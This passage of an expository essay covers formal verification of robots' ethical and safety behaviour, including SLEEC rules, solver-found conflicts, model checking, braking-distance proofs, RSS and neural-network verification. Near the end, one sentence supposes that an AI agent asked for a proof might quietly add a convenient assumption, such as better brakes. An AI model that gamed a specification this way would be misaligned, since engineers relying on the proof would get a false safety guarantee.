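Legal, social and ethical expectations go through the same steps, but they start from much vaguer principles. An ethics standard may call for respect for autonomy, for example, without giving a trigger or a deadline. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe how to turn such principles into rules. Ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers choose a "proxy", something concrete that can stand in for the principle, such as asking for a person's assent in the case of autonomy. They then match the proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognising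 a spoken yes or no, and write a rule about it.

The result is a SLEEC rule, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it covers. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. A SLEEC rule consists of a default duty followed by any number of "unless" clauses. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, give an example for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises in a rehabilitation centre:

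- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage them.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask for their input on the screen.
- Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session, tell the patient and alert the nurse.

The last clause whose condition is true takes priority, so a patient who has done too few repetitions, has already had encouragement and is now in pain will get the nurse. If the clause about pain came before the one about encouragement, the same patient would get a question on a screen.

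This format suits ethical duties because most have exceptions, and people tend to think of exceptions one at a time. But each exception makes it harder to see how a rule will interact with the other rules.

### How a solver finds a conflict

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a home-care robot called ALMI, which helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules concern calls for help:

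- Fire rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Both rules look reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose a man falls, refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm sounds. The fire rule requires a call between minute 1 and minute 3, but the fall rule forbids any call until minute 4, so the robot must break one of them.

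A tool can find this conflict without anybody imagining the scene. It translates the rules into constraints in which the times are unknown. Let s be the time of the alarm and c the time of the call, both in minutes after the fall. Once the man has refused, the rules require:

s ≤ c ≤ s + 2 and c > 4

The tool looks for a situation in which a rule applies but no permitted response remains. Any alarm in the first two minutes is such a situation, because c would have to be at most 4 and also greater than 4. Given s = 1, a solver reports that the constraints are "unsatisfiable", meaning that no value of c meets them all. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in the rule and three in their discussion, but the conflict arises either way.)

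They propose to shorten the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to report a fire. This removes the contradiction but reduces the man's autonomy, because the robot could now call for help against his wishes after a minute even when there is no fire. An exception that lifted the ban when the smoke alarm sounded would respect his refusal better, and Calinescu and colleagues include one in their account of how the robot should behave in operation. A solver can confirm that each repair removes the contradiction, but people have to choose between them.

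The fall rule has a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when help is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues found this with a different check, which tests whether the rules still allow the robot to serve its purpose. They changed the rule so that the ban applies only when the person is responsive. This adds a perception requirement, because the robot must now be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

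Engineers can also check a robot's design against the rules. In one ALMI design, the robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. A model checker produced a run in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took more than four minutes to call for help. Proving that a machine follows a ranking of ethical principles is a separate problem that requires a model of how the machine chooses between plans.

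### What studies of the tools found

The largest study is by Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a driver-attention monitor. The team's tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, looked for four kinds of problem:

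- Conflict: the rules leave the robot no permitted response, either whenever a rule applies or only in particular situations.
- Redundancy: removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- Over-restriction: the rules prevent something the system has to be able to do.
- Insufficiency: the system could obey every rule and still do something its stakeholders want to prevent.

The tool took less than a minute for each system. Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in all. Twenty were conflicts that arise only in particular situations, each involving two or three rules and two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system tracks. People would struggle to find such combinations by reading the rules. The experts had already reviewed the rules by hand, and said that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours.

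Insufficiency was the most common problem and occurred in all nine systems. The experts left gaps more often than they contradicted each other, and they usually fixed problems by adding a rule.

These results have several limits. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, although they worked separately from those who built the tool. The total number of problems is uncertain, because *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The tool also does not check for every kind of situational conflict, so some may exist even when it reports none.

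*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) connects the rules to the rest of the engineering process. Its method starts with values, breaks them down into goals and tasks, and automatically generates SLEEC rules from those. The paper applies the method to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict when a patient switched from full to partial consent during outdoor monitoring. The new consent required the system to stop, but stopping would defeat its monitoring goal. Each rule is linked to the value behind it, so the people resolving the conflict can see that they are weighing autonomy against health.

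De Sanctis and colleagues tested whether a robot can follow such rules while it operates. Their software reads the current conditions, determines which duty applies and instructs the robot to carry it out. In tests with nine rules and 750 sets of randomly chosen conditions, it selected the correct duty every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. In further tests with up to 1,200 clauses, the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, though this growth is unlikely to matter for nine rules.

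However, the 750 tests supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to notice that a patient was in pain. The correct answers also came from the rules. The perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the rules faithfully, but not that the robot would recognise the situations they describe or that the rules are good. De Sanctis and colleagues checked the quality of the rules by interviewing four researchers who work on SLEEC rules, and revised the set after each interview.

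### Whether people can tell what a specification permits

All of this assumes that people can read a specification and see what it allows. Even specialists can write a formula that differs from the English beside it. Silva Junior and colleagues state a goal of restricting monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised, but their formula forbids the use of unauthorised sensors only when the patient's consent status is "full". Taken alone, it would allow the system to use any sensor on a patient who had given partial consent. Another part of their model may cover that case, but a reader who checked only the English would not know to look for the gap.

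Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand specifications in signal temporal logic. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants learned a simple game of capture the flag, in which blue robots on a grid must fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red robot. They then saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to choose one of three answers:

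- every plan that meets the specification wins
- some plans that meet it could lose
- no plan can meet it.

Each participant judged 30 specifications. Some appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants earned more for each correct answer.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. They did well on valid specifications but misjudged most of those that allowed the blue team to lose. This is the more dangerous error, because the reviewer approves a specification that permits failure.

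Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the English version, but it did not significantly affect their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore only part of the difficulty. To judge a specification, a reader has to think of all the behaviour it allows, including unwanted behaviour, and translating the formula into words does not do that for them.

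The participants were new to the task, and an engineer who works with one robot for years may do better. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and a working robot would need far more. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 earlier papers that described formal specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

These findings matter for SLEEC rules, whose developers stress that lawyers and ethicists can read them. People can read a rule without foreseeing its consequences, as the example of the unconscious person on the floor shows. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of permitted behaviour alongside the specification. LEGOS-SLEEC already does something similar: when it finds a problem, it displays the sequence of events that leads to it. Kolyakov and colleagues improved these displays by removing irrelevant details. In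 a trial with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, all four resolved problems faster than with the older version, although the new version also autocompleted their typing.

### Language models as translators and assistants

FRET and the SLEEC tools translate by fixed rules, so they accept only sentences in a set form. Language models can draft formulas from ordinary English, but nothing guarantees that the formula means the same as the sentence. For example, the correct translation of "whenever the alarm sounds, call within two minutes" is G (alarm → F[0,2] call). A model that misplaced a bracket might produce G (alarm) → F[0,2] call, which requires a call only if the alarm sounds all the time, so a robot that ignored a thirty-second alarm would satisfy it.

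Somebody has to review the translation of expectations into checkable requirements, and Siu and colleagues' results suggest that people review such translations badly and tend to approve them. It would be better to obtain two independent translations and have a solver search for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. The reviewer would then only have to judge whether the robot behaved acceptably in that run.

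The SLEEC researchers have so far used language models in supporting roles. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model proposes relations between the terms in a set of rules. A solver treats "meet the user" and "meet the patient" as unrelated events unless the two are specified as the same. The model proposed 103 relations for nine systems, and the ethicist, lawyer, philosopher and psychologist who reviewed them accepted 53. The accepted relations exposed 13 further problems, including six rules that caused a conflict every time they applied. Feng and colleagues had found no conflicts of that kind in the same nine systems because their analysis treated all the terms as independent.

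In other work, a language model explains the solver's findings. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, asked two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology to repair faulty sets of rules within 25 minutes. With the model's explanations and suggestions, both groups repaired all four rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without the model, each group repaired two of four. Both groups used the model in their first round, so practice should have helped them in the unaided round, though tiredness may have hindered them. The result is promising but not conclusive, because only two groups took part.

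In both studies, the language model's mistakes do limited damage because experts can reject a proposed relation, and the model checker retests the repaired rules regardless of the explanation. There is no such safeguard against a mistranslated requirement, because every later check would rely on it being correct.

### Duties that do not fit a rule

Some people object to this approach because they think ethics cannot be reduced to rules. Calinescu and colleagues accept much of this objection. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient.

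The usual reply is that only some duties need to become rules. SLEEC rules govern how a robot responds to particular events, not its overall goals, and engineers need them only where people want evidence that the robot will respond in a certain way. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethics, which covers constraints such as safety that nobody may trade away, from "soft" ethics, which covers values such as privacy, autonomy and fairness that allow some compromise. Hard constraints make good rules because, for example, few people would want a robot to decide for itself whether to report a fire.

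The reply is weaker for soft values, which are the subject of most of the difficult examples. The faults in the ALMI rules came from trying to respect a refusal of help. A rule can still partly protect these values by requiring the robot to ask first, or to bring in a person when the situation is unclear. The exercise rule, for example, ends with an alert to a nurse.

People can also agree on a rule without agreeing on the theory behind it, an advantage that the objection does not address. De Sanctis and colleagues' robot is not allowed to share a patient's data without consent. Three of the experts they interviewed could agree on this rule even though one saw it as a legal requirement and the other two thought it protected autonomy.

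Another response is to let conditions be partly true. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) do this in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* by expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic. This suits conditions such as "the patient is distressed", which have no sharp boundary. But somebody still has to decide how much distress justifies calling the nurse, which is as much an ethical decision as writing the original rule.

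Even a consistent and complete set of rules covers only part of what people expect. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives the rules a precise logical form, still calls for an ethical review of the whole system, which may conclude that nobody should build the robot. Calinescu and colleagues consider it legitimate to cancel the project when stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements, or when the robot would need abilities that nobody can yet provide.

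## Proving properties of decisions and motion

Once engineers have a specification, they can try to prove that the robot meets it. The method depends on whether the specification concerns decisions or motion. A decision usually involves a limited number of options, so a program can check them all. Distance and speed vary continuously, so no program can list every case, and engineers need a proof that covers infinitely many values.

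### Model checking a robot at a kerb

Suppose the milk robot crosses a road in four phases: looking, preparing, crossing and across. It starts to prepare when it sees a clear road, then spends one time step preparing and one crossing. The road is clear, has a car approaching or has a car passing. A clear road may stay clear, or a car may approach. An approaching car passes at the next step, and then the road is clear again. Four phases and three road conditions make twelve possible states.

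The specification is G ¬(crossing ∧ car passing), meaning that the robot is never on the road while a car passes. A model checker begins with the robot looking at a clear road. It lists every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those. After two steps it finds a violation and returns the path that led there, called a counterexample:

| Step | Robot | Road |
|---|---|---|
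| 0 | Looking | Clear |
| 1 | Preparing | Car approaching |
| 2 | Crossing | Car passing |

The robot acted on an outdated observation. The engineers can make it check the road again after preparing and go back to looking if a car has appeared. On the repaired model, the checker reaches nine of the twelve states and then finds no new ones. None of the nine has the robot crossing while a car passes. Every run, however long, stays within those nine states, so this small search covers infinitely many runs.

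The repaired robot still fails the specification F across, which requires it to reach the other side eventually. This time the counterexample is a loop in which a car appears each time the robot prepares, the robot goes back to looking, and the car passes. The engineers could assume that traffic eventually leaves the road clear for two steps in a row, and the robot would then always get across. On a very busy road that assumption may be false, and the robot would need another plan, such as finding a signalled crossing.

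Researchers have used the method on much larger sets of decisions. Farrell and colleagues describe its use on Care-O-bot, a domestic robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. High-level rules control the robot's movement, speech and lights, and users can add new behaviours. The researchers model-checked the decisions these rules produce and helped users verify their own additions.

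The main obstacle is the number of states, because each new fact multiplies it. If one pedestrian can stand on any of 100 squares, the kerb model grows from 12 states to 1,200. With ten pedestrians it has 1.2 × 10²¹, and a computer checking a million states per second would need about 38 million years. Engineers call this state-space explosion. They usually simplify the model, for example by replacing all ten positions with a single fact, whether anybody is within the robot's stopping distance. That reduces the model to 24 states, but they must then show that the simplification does not hide a collision. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that state-space explosion may partly explain the recent growth in theorem proving for robots.

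### Adding probabilities

An ordinary model checker treats a one-in-a-million event the same as a common one, so a robot whose camera can ever miss a pedestrian fails the specification that it must never set off towards a pedestrian. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each step in the model and calculates the chance of a bad outcome, which engineers compare with a limit. If the model also includes choices with no assigned probabilities, the checker can calculate the highest chance of that outcome across all possible choices.

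Suppose a pedestrian is standing in front of the robot. The robot looks three times and sets off only if it sees nobody on all three looks. Each look misses the pedestrian 2 per cent of the time, and the specification allows at most a 0.0001 chance of setting off. The checker works backwards from the robot setting off. With one look left, the chance of that outcome is 0.02. With two left, it is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and with all three left, it is 0.000008, well within the limit.

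This calculation treats the three misses as independent. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the time, dirt on the lens blinds the camera for all three looks. The chance becomes:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.01

The result is more than a thousand times higher and far over the limit. A better camera that missed only 1 per cent of pedestrians would barely change it, whereas a way to detect a dirty lens could reduce it a great deal. The arithmetic in the first calculation was correct, but the engineers had left out the effect of dirt on the lens, and no model checker could have detected that omission.

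Probabilistic methods are still in the minority, but their use is growing. In the survey by Azaiez and colleagues, 21 of the 181 papers stated their properties in a probabilistic temporal logic, while 90 used an ordinary one.

### Checking the reasons for a choice

The kerb model describes what the robot does but not why. To verify the robot's reasons, engineers can write its decision-making part as an agent program, which stores beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, the milk robot's goal of crossing might trigger a plan whose condition is that the robot believes the road is clear and whose action is to start crossing. The agent program makes only the high-level decisions, while conventional control software handles steering and braking.

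A model checker can then examine the program itself. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes one called AJPF, which adapts an existing model checker for Java programs. It can check agents written in several languages, provided the language's interpreter was built with a companion toolkit. Its specifications combine temporal logic with an operator B for "the agent believes". For example, G (start crossing → B road clear) means the robot starts to cross only when it believes the road is clear.

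The check on beliefs would reject a robot that set off for a bad reason but happened to meet no traffic, even though a check on movement alone would accept it. The same technique can distinguish a car that speeds because it is mistaken about the limit from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

A proof about an agent's decisions depends on what the agent believes, and those beliefs may be false. If dirt on the camera lens makes an occupied road look empty, the robot can satisfy the specification and still hit someone. Engineers therefore need separate evidence about perception, which often relies on neural networks and requires other kinds of proof.

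### The 2016 study of ethical choices

An agent program can also hold a ranking of ethical principles and use it to choose between plans. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster verified a program of this kind for an uncrewed aircraft in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper repeats the main definitions. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause φ to be false or allow it to become so. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them, with ties allowed. The aircraft had four, starting with the gravest:

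1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage yourself.
4. Do not damage property.

The agent prefers plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity". In the study's scenario, the aircraft had to make an emergency landing and might have up to four places to do it:

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
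| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

The researchers model-checked the agent's behaviour for every combination of these options (fifteen, if at least one is available). They confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. The ranking therefore produced the behaviour they wanted in this scenario.

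Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues had published an earlier version of the work, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). It assumes that the aircraft's normal plans obey the rules of the air. If those plans run out or fail, a separate planner suggests others and labels each with the principles it might violate. The agent first compares each plan's gravest violation, then breaks ties by comparing the next gravest. A retired air force navigator and a private pilot helped supply three scenarios.

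In one of the three scenarios, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent then turns left, which breaks only a rule of the air, and when that fails too, it returns to base. The researchers proved four properties for this scenario, allowing each plan to succeed or fail. Together, the properties show that the agent picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states. The paper does not report proofs for the other two scenarios.

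The proofs show that the agent follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right. In one of the unproved scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. The paper's text gives hitting the crewed aircraft the highest number, marking it as the worst outcome, and the agent turns left. But the program listing beside the text numbers the same four principles in reverse, so under the paper's own rule the agent would continue towards the crewed aircraft. This is probably a mistake in the listing, but a proof that the agent always follows its ranking would succeed with either set of numbers.

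The method also does not account for how likely or severe a violation is. A plan with a one-in-a-million risk of hurting someone ranks below a plan that is certain to cut the power to a town, as long as the second plan's label mentions only property. The proof also relies on these labels, which the researchers wrote by hand for each scenario. They also assumed that the designers know every context the aircraft might enter.

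*Formal Raising* (2026) accurately summarises the result as a proof that the agent selects the most ethical plan according to a specified policy. It also describes newer work in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. Ghosh and Smith, for example, use deontic logic for a drone whose surroundings change. Such logics can express more kinds of duty, but people still have to decide what the duties are.

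### Testing the ranking itself

Dennis and Fisher now separate properties about whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly from properties about whether the theory gives the right answer in specific scenarios. They compare the second kind to validation.

Their work on ground robots mostly addresses the first kind. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a "governor" that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and selects the most ethical option. In a 2019 study, a robot had to keep a person away from danger, and the researchers used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the ethical code for the test. A model checker tried every way two or three options could compare under each law. It confirmed, for example, that the robot broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only if every alternative broke the first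 or second. Dennis and Fisher state that they did not validate these preferences against what stakeholders value.

People cannot always provide that validation by approving the rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to evacuate its occupants from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The occupants needed the lights on to see their way out, which made a bad consequence the means to a good one. The house therefore did not evacuate them, although evacuation would have had a total value of 9.

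Each part of this description looks harmless, and a stakeholder could easily have approved it. The designers found the fault because they checked a specific expectation, that the house should always evacuate in a fire. They couldn't agree on a repair when they first published the system. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain that leads to safety.

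### The safe distance for a moving robot

The kerb model needed only twelve states because it reduced traffic to three conditions. For real motion, engineers use theorem proving, which works with formulas.

Suppose the milk robot is heading for a wall at speed v. It can brake at a rate of at least b and accelerate at a rate of at most A, and it makes a new decision at least every e seconds. In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole period before it brakes:

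- While accelerating, it covers ev + Ae²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Ae.
- It then takes (v + Ae)/b seconds to stop, at half that speed on average, and so covers (v + Ae)²/(2b).

It may therefore accelerate only if its distance from the wall is greater than

ev + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/(2b)

With v = 1.5 m/s, b = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and e = 0.5 s, the first part is 0.8125 m and the second is 1.53125 m, for a total of about 2.34 m. Braking immediately from 1.5 m/s would take only 1.125 m, so the half-second between decisions and the acceleration possible during it more than double the distance.

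This covers a single decision. To cover the thousands in a journey, the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every cycle keeps true. Here the invariant is that the distance to the wall is greater than the robot's current braking distance, v²/(2b). If the robot accelerates, the formula above ensures that it still has room to brake at the end of the period. If it brakes for t seconds, it moves forward by vt − bt²/2, and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount. The invariant therefore holds after every cycle, so the robot always has room to stop and never touches the wall. Because the proof uses variables instead of specific numbers, it applies to every robot that fits the description.

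### A machine-checked proof for ground robots

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved this result and several harder ones with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. One formula, start → [program] safe, contains both the robot's program and the differential equations for its motion. It means that every run of the program from a permitted starting state leads only to safe states. Their robot can drive along curves, and their condition for stationary obstacles is the one above, rearranged.

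Moving obstacles made safety harder to define, because no design can stop a cyclist from deliberately riding into a robot. The paper therefore proves "passive safety", meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens. If people and vehicles move no faster than V, the safe distance increases by V multiplied by the time the robot may need to stop. For the milk robot that time is 2.25 seconds, so a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s adds about 3.4 m. A passively safe robot might still stop right in front of somebody, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove a "friendly" version, in which the robot leaves others enough room to react and brake.

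These guarantees can make a robot very slow. In one of the paper's examples, a robot passing within 0.25 m of a door frame may travel at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. With different values, it could not go through the door at all. The researchers therefore also proved that a safe robot can still reach its destination and cross an intersection. The intersection proof raised the same difficulty as the example of the robot at the kerb, because an obstacle could block the intersection for ever. The researchers solved this by assuming that obstacles keep moving at some minimum speed.

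A proof does not rule out errors in the rest of the paper. The paper's table of safe distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. In the first example, the table gives 0.61 m, but the proved formula gives about 1.70 m. An engineer who used the table's figure would lose the safety guarantee that the proof provides.

Other researchers have applied the method to cars. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a car on a single lane avoids collisions, except from starting positions where a crash is already unavoidable.

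### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The best-known application of these ideas to road traffic is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel proposed in 2017. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that each RSS rule combines a condition that the car can check immediately, such as a minimum distance, with a "proper response", such as braking, that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition is true.

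For two cars in one lane, the required gap is the robot's safe distance minus the braking distance of the car in front:

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its comfortable braking rate. The car in front travels at w and can brake at up to c. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Hasuo cites example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². With both cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the required gap is about 34 m.

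No rule can protect a car that others deliberately box in and hit, so RSS assumes that other drivers follow five principles, including not cutting in recklessly and treating right of way as "given, not taken". Its developers have to show that their own car follows them too. If everybody complies, there are no collisions in the situations the rules cover. If somebody doesn't, the principles help identify who was responsible, which is useful to manufacturers worried about liability. However, a car that is never to blame can still be in a crash. Showing that a car behaves responsibly is also less rigorous than the safety proof, because the principles are informal.

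In 2022 the existing proofs of RSS rules were mathematical but not machine-checked, and Hasuo warned of human error in complicated scenarios. Several groups have formalised parts of the approach, some starting before 2022. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in deontic logic, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses a logic in which each statement has four parts, P, α, Q and S, and means that if P is true at the start, the driving program α finishes with Q true and S remains true throughout. P might be the RSS condition, Q the goal and S the absence of a collision.

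The goal matters because avoiding collisions is not enough to complete a manoeuvre. To pull over on the hard shoulder, a car must change lanes, possibly more than once, and then stop at the right place. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how researchers split this task into stages and work backwards, calculating what each stage needs from the one before.

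*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that every driving scenario needs its own rule and its own proof. Splitting tasks into stages helps because results for each stage can contribute to a result for the whole manoeuvre, but the number of scenarios remains enormous. Proving that a complete car obeys the rules is also hard when its software includes machine learning. Hasuo suggests working around this by surrounding the complex controller with simpler, verified software that can take over when a rule is about to be broken.

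### When the assumptions fail

The main objection to all these proofs is that they only prove properties of a model. Mitsch and colleagues accept this objection, noting that formal verification can show that a model has no faults of a certain kind but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

The RSS proof, for example, assumes that the car in front can brake harder than the car behind will. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines cases where this assumption is false and adds a term to the RSS formula to cover them. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², and a lorry ahead of it, travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at only 2 m/s². Both need 25 m to stop, so with an instant reaction the original formula requires no gap. But the car is faster at first and would hit the lorry well before either had stopped, unless the gap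 was more than 8.3 m.

They also list many reasons why nobody knows the braking rates exactly. Ice, slopes, bends and worn or wet brakes all reduce a car's ability to brake, and the car in front may have better tyres. Engineers could assume the worst value for every factor, but few people would probably buy a car that always kept the distance it needs on an icy hill.

Supporters of formal proof have several replies. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so others can test or dispute them. Engineers can also choose conservative limits. If they prove a robot safe for any braking rate above 1 m/s², they don't need to know the exact rate, and if its position may be wrong by up to 10 cm, they can add 10 cm to the safe distance. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry flat road and icy slope, with a separate proof for each. The remaining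 uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in. Monitors can check some of the assumptions during operation.

Another reply is that some methods verify the software itself, not only a model of it. Model checkers such as AJPF work directly on the agent program. Mitsch and colleagues cite a project that used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program correctly implements an obstacle-avoidance algorithm. That project's argument about the robot's motion was informal, and Mitsch and colleagues prove that part, so the two results complement each other.

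These replies are convincing for quantities that engineers can measure and limit, such as braking rates, delays and sensor errors. They are weaker for events that nobody thought to include, such as the dirt on the lens. They do not help with the ranking of ethical principles, because no measurement could show that the ranking is correct.

### What cheaper proofs would change

Machine-checked proofs have usually taken a lot of skilled work, but the amount is falling. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives an example from ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. Researchers had proved it safe using one description of safe advice, but a real controller needs a different description that it can compute quickly. Transferring the proof by hand took more than 200 tactics, the commands that direct a theorem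 prover. A new method for reusing a proof after a local change to the model took 16.

AI agents could reduce the effort of proof much further. They already write machine-checked proofs in pure mathematics. A proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning.

There is no obvious reason why agents could not also write proofs about robots. This would greatly help RSS developers, who need a separate proof for each of a huge number of scenarios. Engineers could quickly redo proofs after changing a design late in development, which would ease one of the 2014 working group's main worries.

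However, mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem says before anybody proves it, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. No such agreement exists on what it means for a milk robot to behave safely and considerately. An agent could produce a valid proof that a car keeps the distance in the original RSS formula, and the car would still hit the lorry. An agent told to deliver a proof might also add a convenient assumption, such as better brakes than the car has. People therefore need to settle the specification and assumptions before the agent starts, and check afterwards that it has not changed them.

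If proofs took little effort, engineers could remove each assumption in turn to see which ones the result depends on. An attempt to prove RSS without its assumption about braking would have exposed the problem with the lorry. Engineers could also check a specification against hundreds of expected outcomes, as Dennis and Fisher did when they required the smart home to evacuate. But people would still have to supply those expectations and measure how brakes and cameras perform in practice. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work will consist of judging specifications. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged them correctly less than half the time.

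## Verifying components that were trained rather than programmed

A robot's beliefs about its surroundings often come from a learned component, usually a neural network. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between explicit rules and learned components as a compromise, because rules are usually easier to verify but learned components handle large problems better.

A trained network is still an exact mathematical function, so engineers can prove properties of it. But the numbers inside it have no individual meaning, so nobody can read them to see why the network behaves well. A verifier instead has to calculate what the network could do.

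### The verification problem

Engineers choose a set of inputs and a set of outputs that would be unsafe. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the problem as

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

This formula is true if some input x in the set P makes the network N produce an output in the unsafe set Q. If a tool shows that no such input exists, the network is safe for every input in P. If the tool finds one, that input is a counterexample.

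Many networks consist largely of a simple operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small network might contain two of them:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires y never to exceed 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, carries a range through each step of the calculation. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2.

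That result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every possible output along with some impossible ones. It neither proves the specification nor provides a counterexample, because no input gives y = 2. The method does not account for the fact that the two differences always have opposite signs, which means the two ReLUs cannot both be positive.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers this fact. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second ReLU is zero and y = x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, the first ReLU is zero and y = x2 − x1. Both differences are at most 1, so y ≤ 1, which proves the specification.

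Verification can take a long time because each ReLU that could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases to check. With 300 of them, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

Tools can also split the inputs. Cutting both ranges in half gives four smaller boxes, and interval bounds prove y ≤ 1 in each. This works well for a controller with five inputs, where halving every range gives 32 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, so halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Tools for image networks therefore usually split on neurons instead.

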